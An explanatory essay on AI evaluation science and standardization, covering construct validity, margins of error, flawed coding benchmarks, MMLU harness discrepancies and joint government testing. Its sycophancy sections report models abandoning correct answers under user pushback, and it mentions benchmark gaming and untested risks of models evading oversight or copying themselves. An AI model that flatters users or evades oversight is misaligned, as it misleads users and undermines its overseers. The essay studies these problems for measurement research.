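# Does Early Standardization of AI Evaluations Speed Up or Hold Back the Science of Evaluation?

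## What an AI evaluation is made of, and what a standard can fix

An AI evaluation is a procedure that produces evidence about what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers evaluate models before release, governments look for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and buyers use published scores to choose between products. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which let people compare systems using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule.

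Governments, standards bodies and companies are now agreeing on common ways to evaluate AI systems, while researchers still dispute what many of the tests measure. Supporters of early standardization expect common methods to make results comparable and to lead to funding for shared tools. Critics expect them to preserve immature practice. The two sides can easily end up arguing about different things, because an evaluation has several parts and people can standardize one without the others.

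### One evaluation, part by part

Suppose a laboratory gives a language model 500 multiple-choice science questions. The model answers 400 correctly, and the laboratory publishes a score of 80%.

The construct is the ability, tendency or risk that the testers want to measure and cannot observe directly. One example is the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, given in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Answering such questions is a modest construct, close to the test itself. The same 500 questions would be weaker evidence for a more ambitious construct, such as "usefulness to a working chemist".

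The task set is the 500 questions with their answer key. The protocol specifies the wording of the prompt, whether the model may search the web or run code, how many attempts it gets, and how much computing it may use. Software called the harness gives the model the questions and scores its answers. Even for multiple choice, where the harness only has to compare a letter with the key, someone has to decide how to score a refusal or an answer like "B, or possibly C". For open-ended questions, another language model often grades the answers, and the network advises evaluators to check those grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

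Statistical analysis turns 500 right-or-wrong marks into a score with a margin of error. The proper width of that margin depends on what the score is supposed to describe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these particular questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of questions like them. Call n the number of questions and K the number of times the model attempts each one. Let W be the model's average inconsistency on a single question, and B the variation in its success rate from one question to another, both expressed as variances. The squared standard error is then:

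- for benchmark accuracy, W / (nK)
- for generalized accuracy, (B + W/K) / n

At 80% correct, B and W add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If W is 0.04, one run through the 500 questions gives a 95% margin of about ±1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and ±3.5 points for generalized accuracy. Running the whole set ten times shrinks the margins to about ±0.6 and ±3.1. Repetition averages out the model's inconsistency, but the margin for generalized accuracy stays wide because there are still only 500 questions. One laboratory could therefore publish "80%, ±0.6" and another "80%, ±3.1" from identical data. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice of measure can determine whether one model counts as better than the other.

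The last two parts are the report and the pass mark. The report is the published account of everything above. A pass mark, which many evaluations don't have, is a threshold that triggers a decision. For example, a company might require extra safety checks before releasing any model that scores over 85%.

### How a test can be reproducible and still wrong

A test is reliable if it gives about the same score when the same team repeats it under the same conditions. Its result is reproducible if another team that follows the same description gets the same result, within the stated error. Its construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

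An average score can hide poor reliability. NIST analysed two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task consisted of word problems about simple tables, and the other of judging whether logical arguments are valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each, but they were more consistent on any given table question than on any given logic question.

Construct validity can fail even when reliability and reproducibility are excellent. Suppose the model's training data included a public website with the 500 science questions and their answers. Ten laboratories download the same harness, use the same prompt, allow one attempt and no tools, and all get scores between 79% and 81%. But when a researcher writes 500 new questions on the same topics and at the same difficulty, the model scores 55%. The original score partly measured recall. The margin of ±3.5 points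 did not account for this error, because it is valid only if the old questions resemble unseen ones, and for this model they did not. A standard that fixed only the harness, the prompt and the number of attempts would have led every laboratory to repeat the error.

The gap can also open without any leaked answers. Keller, Steed and Bergman note in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST research blog post, that people often make claims about "mathematical reasoning" based on accuracy on maths problems. Validity is therefore a property of how a score is interpreted. A score of 80%, achieved without leaked answers, may be good evidence that a model can answer exam questions of this type but poor evidence that it can help in a laboratory.

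Reproducibility is still necessary. If a second laboratory gets 68% because its grader rejects long answers, a reader cannot tell how much of either laboratory's score comes from the model.

### Five layers and three degrees of force

A standard is a documented, agreed way of doing something. For an evaluation, the agreement can cover any of five layers.

| Layer | What agreement would mean for the science test |
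|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Attempt", "accuracy" and "graduate-level" have the same meaning in every laboratory |
| Reporting | Each laboratory chooses its own method and publishes its prompts, tools, attempts, budget and margin of error |
| Procedure | All laboratories use one prompt format, one attempt, no tools and the same grading rules |
| Task set and metric | All laboratories use these 500 questions and report the share correct |
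| Pass mark | A score over 85% triggers extra safety checks |

The layers differ in how far standardizing one also fixes the others. A reporting rule leaves every other choice free. A pass mark of 85% means little unless everyone also uses the same questions and much the same procedure, so whoever sets a pass mark also fixes most of the rest, whether or not they intend to. The construct has no layer of its own, since a vocabulary can define it on paper but the task set determines what the test measures in practice.

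Even a vocabulary can be more or less binding. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, describes the terms that different groups already use instead of proposing a new taxonomy for everyone to adopt.

Standards also differ in how binding they are. Guidance is advice that nobody has to follow. For example, in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A consensus standard is a more formal document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", according to the international definition used in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report written under an agreement with NIST. Such standards remain voluntary until a regulator makes them legal requirements.

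A text can gain force without being changed if standards refer to it. NIST notes in the presentation *The International AI Standards Landscape* that standards now refer explicitly to its AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote as voluntary guidance. NIST staff also write early text for standards bodies to take up, through a project called Zero Drafts. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between voluntary guidance and law, since companies choose whether to sign it but can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. These requirements describe qualities a test should have, so a company could meet them with many different tests.

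A task set needs more than official backing to become a standard. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with NIST's AI centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Government agencies may find DualChem useful, but it did not come out of a consensus process.

All of these are documentary standards. In physics and engineering, "standard" can also mean a measurement standard, which is an object or experiment that realises a unit so that others can calibrate their instruments against it. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. AI evaluation has no comparable unit of scientific ability. A shared question set resembles the cylinder in that two laboratories can test against the same thing. But unlike the cylinder, which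 defined the kilogram, a set of 500 questions only samples the construct, and a model can learn the questions.

### How far standardization had gone by December 2026

Most of what exists is guidance, and much of that is still in draft. The central American document is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the initial public draft for comment from 30 January to 31 March 2026. NIST appears not to have made it final, since its AI centre's list of updates showed no final version in early December and the International Network's July guidance still linked to the draft. NIST has published AI 800-3, the report on statistical models. Its *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a method for building customized assessments, is a draft whose comment period closed on 6 October.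 NIST announced another draft on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system's help. The International Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and followed it with the July guidance. The joint AI committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, which writes consensus standards, has published a vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) and a specification for measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things (ISO/IEC TS 4213, 2022). Its projects include a series on testing AI and a document on metrics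 for language tasks.

NIST does not regard every layer as equally ready for standardization. Its standards presentation lists terminology and the methods and metrics of testing as urgent and ready, and test datasets and conformity assessment (checking that a product or process meets a standard) as needing more scientific work first. That ranking is in some tension with questions that NIST's own researchers leave open. Keller and colleagues ask how designers can establish construct validity at all, which metrics suit which goals, and what valid methods for creating and grading benchmarks would be. The two positions can be reconciled if "ready" applies to general rules for testing and not to any specific test, but then much depends on where a committee draws the line between a general rule and a specific test.

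### What "speeds" and "stunts" would look like

The claim that common methods speed up or stunt the science of evaluation is about change over time, so testing it requires quantities that someone can track.

One measure is repair time, which runs from the day a researcher demonstrates a flaw to the day most users have moved to a better method. If someone shows that 40 of the 500 answers in the key are wrong, and laboratories still report scores on the old key two years later, the field is being held back. Another measure is the number of independent methods in use for the same construct. A multiple-choice test, a written examination and a practical exercise would count as three ways to measure scientific ability, but three harnesses running the same 500 questions would count as one. A fall in this number could mean that researchers discarded bad methods, or that money and attention went to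 the official method before anyone had properly tested the alternatives.

Agreement between laboratories is easier to measure, using the spread of scores when several teams test the same model. It is also the weakest evidence of scientific progress, because agreement should rise almost automatically once everyone follows the same instructions. Even the leaked science questions produced near-perfect agreement. Success in predicting behaviour in real use bears most directly on whether a test measures anything worth knowing, but it is much harder to establish, because someone has to follow the systems after release and record, say, whether the models with higher science scores really give chemists more help.

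On these terms, standardization speeds up the science if prediction improves and flaws are repaired sooner than they otherwise would be. It holds the science back if laboratories agree more closely while prediction stays flat, repairs take longer and rival methods disappear. A standard could also have mixed effects, improving prediction for today's models but leaving evaluators badly prepared for the next kind of system because fewer alternative methods remain. People who accept the same measurements could then disagree about whether the standard helped, depending on whether they care more about the next two years or the next ten.

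Much of the difficulty is in the words "than they otherwise would," which are the subject of Lane's report. Lane defines the impact of a standard as the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome had it never existed. Suppose that laboratories' scores for the same model differ by 9 points before a reporting standard and by 3 points a year afterwards. If the spread on comparable tests without a standard also fell, from 9 points to 5, the standard accounts for only 2 points of the 6-point reduction. Lane notes that the appropriate comparison may instead be with a different standard.

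Finding a fair comparison group is hard. Firms that help to write a standard probably differ from those that don't. For example, a laboratory that sends staff to a committee on careful reporting may well have been reporting carefully already. Lane suggests comparing how the two groups change over time instead of comparing their levels. This accounts for fixed differences between the groups, but not for laboratories that were already improving faster. Several standards may also take effect together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Lane warns that there will sometimes be too few cases, or too many confounding factors, for a full assessment.

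Publishing a standard achieves nothing by itself, so Lane treats adoption as the main outcome to look for. Possible signs of adoption include download counts, citations, surveys of potential users, and checks of whether published material follows the standard. Such checks suit AI evaluation well because developers publish many of their results.

Lane proposes an approach but reports no results. Lane says that nobody has applied it to AI standards or any other standards, and that earlier work on whether standards meet their goals is scarce and mostly descriptive. Lane also writes that consensus standards developed with their intended users "inevitably increase innovation" and trust, but offers no data for this claim, which the method is meant to test. Lane also acknowledges that governments can use technical standards as barriers to trade.

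The records that such a study would need are mostly missing too. An earlier version of *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024) quotes NIST's observation that most standards bodies do not track the impact of their standards after completing them. Lane recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect. This is still partly possible for NIST AI 800-2, which is a draft, but any laboratories that already follow it would make the baseline less accurate.

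## Whether AI tests measure what they claim to measure

Critics who say that standards are coming too early assume that researchers do not yet know how to measure what the standards cover. Researchers can check how far this is true by using the methods psychologists developed when they had the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality. These methods for judging a test also apply to AI benchmarks, even where the psychological tests themselves do not.

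### How researchers argue that a test is valid

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of its members, explained the committee's main innovation, construct validity. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle may care only whether the score predicts their job performance. Construct validity becomes necessary when a test is meant to measure something, such as anxiety, that has no outside measure everyone accepts.

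Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) This shows how well the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat too. They then suppose that the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The full set of results fits a test of anxiety but not a test of ambition.

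This kind of argument uses four types of evidence. The table applies them to a benchmark of coding ability and to tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

| Evidence | Coding benchmark | Sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Are the tasks a fair sample of programming work? | Do the conversations cover the main ways of being sycophantic? |
| Outside criterion | Would a project's maintainers accept the code? | Does the model give way to real users? |
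| Agreement with related measures | Do other ways of judging code give similar results? | Do other tests and human judges agree? |
| Divergence from unrelated measures | Is the score independent of having seen the answers? | Is the score independent of how much the model knows? |

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state how valid a test is instead of simply declaring it valid. Their example is a creativity test, with creativity defined as separate from knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity, so creativity accounts for at most 84%. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a practical problem that calls for some creativity, 36% (0.60²) is a tentative lower bound on creativity's share.

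None of this works unless people agree on what the construct means. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it isn't. A standards committee whose members mean different things by "deception" would have the same problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a remedy that Wallach and colleagues have proposed for AI. Researchers start with a loose background concept, choose one explicit definition for a particular purpose, and only then build a test and check it against that definition. An engineer and a cognitive scientist may need different definitions of "mathematical ability", and so different tests.

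### A benchmark of coding ability

SWE-bench Verified tests a model on 500 problems reported in 12 open-source software projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and the benchmark runs tests to check whether it works. Because the problems are real, they seem well suited to measuring how well a model can fix software.

Real problems can still make poor test questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company concluded SWE-bench Verified had serious design flaws and contamination, meaning that test material had leaked into training data. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken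 (34.1%). Some tests rejected good solutions because they required details missing from the instructions, while others checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes.

These flaws push scores in opposite directions, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for them. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at most about 70 points can come from sound tasks, so at least about 10 of the 80 points came from broken ones. Some of those solutions may have been correct, but passing the test doesn't show that they were. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

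Researchers can check a coding test's results against the judgment of the people who decide what goes into a software project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests, for reasons ranging from untidy code to failure to solve the problem.

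The maintainers' judgment is also an imperfect criterion, since they approved only 68% of 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI fixes by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

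Agreement between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro would be weak evidence that either measures what it claims to, because both take their tasks and tests from project histories and could share the same faults. Project maintainers' judgement is a more independent check, and it only partly agreed with the automated scores. More of Claude 4 Opus's fixes passed the automated tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the share that maintainers would accept was hardly higher. Many of the additional passing fixes fell short on code quality.

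The benchmark does worst on divergence. A score for coding ability should not depend on having seen the answers, yet OpenAI found contamination. Branford and Kraft also report a suspicion that developers tailor their training to the benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching. A rise in a pupil's test score is genuine if coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of what the pupil can do.

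### Tests of sycophancy

In a typical sycophancy test, the evaluator asks a question, disagrees with the model's answer, and records whether the model changes it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a 2026 audit of one such benchmark, cites a result by Laban and colleagues that ten models reversed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked only "are you sure?"

Evaluators have not agreed on what sycophancy tests should contain. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits the SycEval benchmark and points out that it varies the timing and strength of the user's disagreement together, so it is hard to tell which one changed the model's answer. Another benchmark, ELEPHANT, tests whether a model protects a user's flattering view of themselves. A model could stick to a correct sum when a user disputes it and still assure a user that they behaved perfectly in a quarrel, so its ranking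 would depend on which benchmark the evaluator picked.

The obvious outside criterion is how the model treats real users, but observing that takes many conversations. Asking the model about itself is much easier. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluators cannot infer behaviour in deployment from such answers. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also found that broad personality inventories predicted behaviour on specific tasks poorly, but questions about the particular behaviour did considerably better under the right conditions. One condition was that the questions and the task were in the same session. Users talk to a deployed model in other sessions, and the paper warns that evaluators who ignore the conditions may be falsely reassured.

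Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why a questionnaire that works on people may fail on models. Psychologists often describe the answer to item *i* as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects it, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. Comparing people with models requires measurement invariance: anyone with the same level of the trait, human or machine, must have the same chances of giving each answer. Researchers estimated the constants on people, and nothing guarantees that they hold for a language model. Take a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything. Personality tests score some items in reverse, so its answers count as a mixture of 4s and 2s and can average 3. Human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would appear to have a normal human personality.

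The evidence on agreement between judges is more encouraging. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a rating scale refined in three studies with human raters. Three language models then used the scale, and all three could tell a chatbot set up to be more sycophantic from one set up to be less so. Each model rated each conversation only once, though, so it is unclear how far they agree on individual conversations. The scale may also combine things that should be measured separately. Higher scores for excitement, one part of the scale, went with more trust in the chatbot and a stronger wish to use it, whereas other parts showed the opposite pattern.

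To test divergence, an evaluator has to separate sycophancy from ignorance, since a model that does not know the answer may be right to defer. Imagine two models that each give way on 20% of the questions they first answered correctly and 70% of those they got wrong. Out of 100 questions, the first model initially gets 60 right and changes 12 + 28 = 40 answers. The second gets 90 right and changes 18 + 7 = 25. Counting every changed answer makes the first model look much more sycophantic, although both give way at the same rate when they know the answer.

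*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) avoids this by counting only the questions that the model first answered correctly. Even then, models tended to abandon correct answers more often in the languages where they were more accurate. For Llama on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the correlation between accuracy and sycophancy was 0.83. This correlation is based on six languages, so it needs more testing, but it does not support the idea that more knowledgeable models are less sycophantic.

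Other tests of tendencies have similar problems. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites earlier findings that many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, closely track general capability, which lets developers present a more capable model as a safer one. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful tools, found little connection between its scores and capability. But models chose the harmful tools more often when the tools' names no longer signalled danger, so the score depends partly on how the tools are named.

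### How often benchmark designers give evidence

Two examples could be unrepresentative. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field more broadly, starting with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

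The reviewers filled in a questionnaire on each article's construct, tasks, scoring and claims. Two reviewers coded 46 randomly chosen articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, they would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time. The percentages below are therefore approximate.

- 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About 41% of the whole sample therefore had a widely accepted definition.
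- 12.3% took all their questions from whatever data was easily available, and another 27.0% took some of them that way.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar constructs, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity.

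The last figure is generous, because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. A benchmark can still be valid when evidence for its validity is missing. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, though leaked answers have probably raised scores. They are more doubtful about using it to measure logical reasoning. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, and anything after 2024.

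More recent work has found similar problems in tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Caban also cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Most of the relevant questions concerned hallucination, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. A standard built on the existing public questions would not test for those risks.

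*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) says that, for the field to mature, metrics should track performance in real use, researchers should keep refining them, and institutions should provide money, tools and norms. Refinement can change the construct being measured, as it did in car safety. Regulators first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects the people inside it, and in Europe later on pedestrians and cyclists as well. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues suggest that monitoring after release might show that users misunderstand code that works, and evaluators could then add a test of how readable the code is.

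Their list supports both sides of the argument about standards. Institutions can pay for work that no single laboratory would do, and evaluation is getting expensive. One run of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. But if the construct keeps changing, a standard that defines it early will have to change too.

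### From one set of questions to the wider population

It matters that so few articles include any statistical testing, because a score can be uncertain in two ways. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and the difference is easiest to see with two extreme models.

Models A and B both score 80% on the same 100 questions. Model A always gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Model B has an 80% chance of getting each question right on every attempt. The table gives 95% margins of error in percentage points.

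| | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 100 runs | Generalized accuracy, 1 run | Generalized accuracy, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | ±7.8 | ±7.8 |
| Model B | ±7.8 | ±0.8 | ±7.8 | ±0.8 |

Running Model A again gives the evaluator no new information, because the only uncertainty is whether these 100 questions were unusually easy or hard for it. The choice of questions makes no difference for Model B, so repeating the test removes nearly all the uncertainty. Real models fall somewhere between the two, and an evaluator cannot tell where from a single run.

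NIST tested 22 leading language models on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The usual way to estimate error, dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid margins of error for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

NIST's alternative is a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical technique well established in other fields. In its simplest form, it treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, shows similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins, but the technique requires more assumptions about the data. The technique also showed that the difficulty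 question writers had assigned to GPQA-Diamond questions was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for models and for people, or the labels were wrong.

Generalized accuracy also depends on what counts as the wider population of questions. The calculation treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of that population, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling. When designers pick whatever questions are easily available, the formula still produces a margin of error, but it is unclear which population that margin describes.

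### How NIST decides what is ready

NIST's ranking of topics for standardization, which puts test methods ahead of test datasets, comes from NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), also known as NIST AI 100-5. NIST ranked each topic on the degree to which:

- people widely recognise a well-defined need for an international standard;
- involvement from around the world would make the standard better, faster to produce or more widely used;
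- delivering it promptly would make it more useful, for example as a basis for other standards;
- the scientific groundwork exists or "can be enhanced" to support it.

Only the last of these is about the science, and even that one allows for unfinished work. A topic can therefore rank high partly because people want a standard soon.

| Tier | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology; test methods and metrics | Research gives a strong basis for at least one part of the topic |
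| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Test datasets; conformity assessment; energy use | Measurement research is incomplete, or other standards have to come first |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Explaining how AI systems reach their outputs | Basic research remains to be done |

The test methods that NIST calls "ready" are not all equally developed. NIST says general techniques, such as demonstrating construct validity, have a good foundation. It says further work may be needed on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and on measuring effects on people in realistic settings. More work may also be needed to decide which methods work best for some risks, including risks to safety. Datasets come later because people first have to agree on what to test and how.

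This order is defensible. Psychologists have written about how to demonstrate construct validity since 1955, so a committee could require developers to present evidence of it without choosing a test for them. The benchmark reviews show that many developers would have little evidence to present.

NIST also warns that a standard that tries to get ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". It acknowledges that it applied its criteria qualitatively and that the field needs more rigorous ways to judge readiness. The reissue, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), made only minor editorial changes, so the ranking is essentially a judgement from mid-2024.

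In July 2026 NIST announced a programme to test models on data that developers cannot see, the news site PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST will supply common data, metrics and scoring. The programme is a testing service, not a consensus standard, but it puts shared test data into use in an area that NIST had earlier ranked as needing more work. Hiding the questions addresses only the problem of leaked answers, and the questions can still be a poor sample of the construct.

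### Whether standards follow from knowledge

In its warning, NIST assumes that the science comes before the standards. *We need a Science of Evals*, an essay by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes how a field might move from one to the other. In a young field, researchers explore and define basic terms. As it matures, companies, academics and governments informally agree on good practice. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and is ready for laws to rely on it. Apollo compares these three stages to aviation in its first years, aviation from about 1920 to 1950, and aviation after about 1960.

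Apollo itself described evaluations of dangerous capabilities as still very young. It cited research in which small changes to prompt format moved accuracy by up to 76 points. It also listed questions that a mature field should be able to answer, including what exactly an evaluation measures and how well results on current systems predict those on future ones.

One reader replied on an online forum that the essay put too much weight on the structure of the field. The reader argued that standards and influence on policy follow from a field's body of knowledge, and that what a field can standardize depends on what it studies. Biologists would like bounds as strict as those in physics, but living things are messier. The reader thought evaluators should concentrate on prediction by collecting cases where one fact about a model reliably predicts another, and worried that copying engineering practice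 could distract them from this. Aircraft designers can list most of the conditions a wing will operate under, such as temperature, pressure and speed, but the conditions a language model is used in vary in far more ways.

The reply was that the essay also sought understanding that leads to better predictions, and that it would have done harm if readers came away wanting standardised numbers first. The reply still held that evaluators should try to capture most of the variation in conditions, even if that takes more complicated tests. The remaining disagreement is about how far aviation is a useful guide. If models behave regularly enough for tests to cover most of the conditions that matter, shared procedures could develop much as they did for aircraft. Otherwise, evaluators may have to settle for standards that apply to one use at a time.

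## How common methods make results reproducible and comparable

People who want common methods soon do not have to show that today's tests measure what they claim to. They have to show that evaluators would learn more by agreeing on some choices now than by each making their own. Their case rests on four claims:

- Reproducibility: if a description fixes the prompt, tools, budget and scoring, a second team that gets a different result knows there is a mistake to look for.
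- Comparability: if two models take a test under the same conditions, a difference in conditions cannot explain the gap between their scores.
- Shared infrastructure: if many teams need the same software, one team can build it and the others can work on something else.
- Pressure for rigor: if many people use a public method, more of them have a reason to look for faults in it, and a developer finds it harder to pick whichever settings flatter its own model.

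The evidence is strongest for reproducibility and thinnest for rigor.

### One benchmark, three programs

In 2023 the LLaMA model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was far lower on a public leaderboard than in its developers' own paper. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, investigated. Its *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how three different programs were putting the same questions to models.

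The programs disagreed about what counts as an answer. The benchmark's original program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest. HELM, Stanford University's program, uses the text that the model would actually write, so a model that would rather write "Zygote" than any of the four letters gets no credit. The third program, a harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter together with the text that follows it. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

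| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B scores below both LLaMA models with the first two programs but above both with the third. GPT-NeoX-20B does little better than guessing with the first two and scores more than 7 points higher with the third. A researcher who had made a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with the third program would have got 48.8%, compared it with the published 63.7%, and probably concluded that the training had gone wrong.

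EleutherAI's contributors rewrote their MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. But Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found published MMLU scores hard to compare, and offered a leaderboard that used one set of simple prompts and recorded every prompt and answer.

Differences in test setup now affect scores on multiple-choice questions less than they once did. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The libraries word their instructions differently, and their default temperature, a setting for how random the model's output is, ranges from 0 to 1. Yet when Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on one recent model, the model's average scores stayed between 74% and 80%, a spread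 that was not statistically significant with so few questions. Developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores also matched independent runs.

### Three institutes and one model

Governments ran into the same difficulty when they first tried to test a model together. The International Network, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published three joint testing exercises. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* covers the first, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B in October and November 2024.

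On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two teams used the same examples. The American team got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules for picking the final answer out of its text. Once this was corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the gap between the highest and lowest results fell from 6.5 points to 1.6. The American and British margins of error, ±0.5 and ±0.6, did not account for differences between teams' methods because they covered only the variation within one team's method.

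The teams also got different scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, though nobody had made a mistake. The British score was 73.3, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason and had spent extra time improving the prompt, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do should work hard on the prompt, but perhaps not one interested in ordinary use. The network responded by reporting the range of results across the different approaches.

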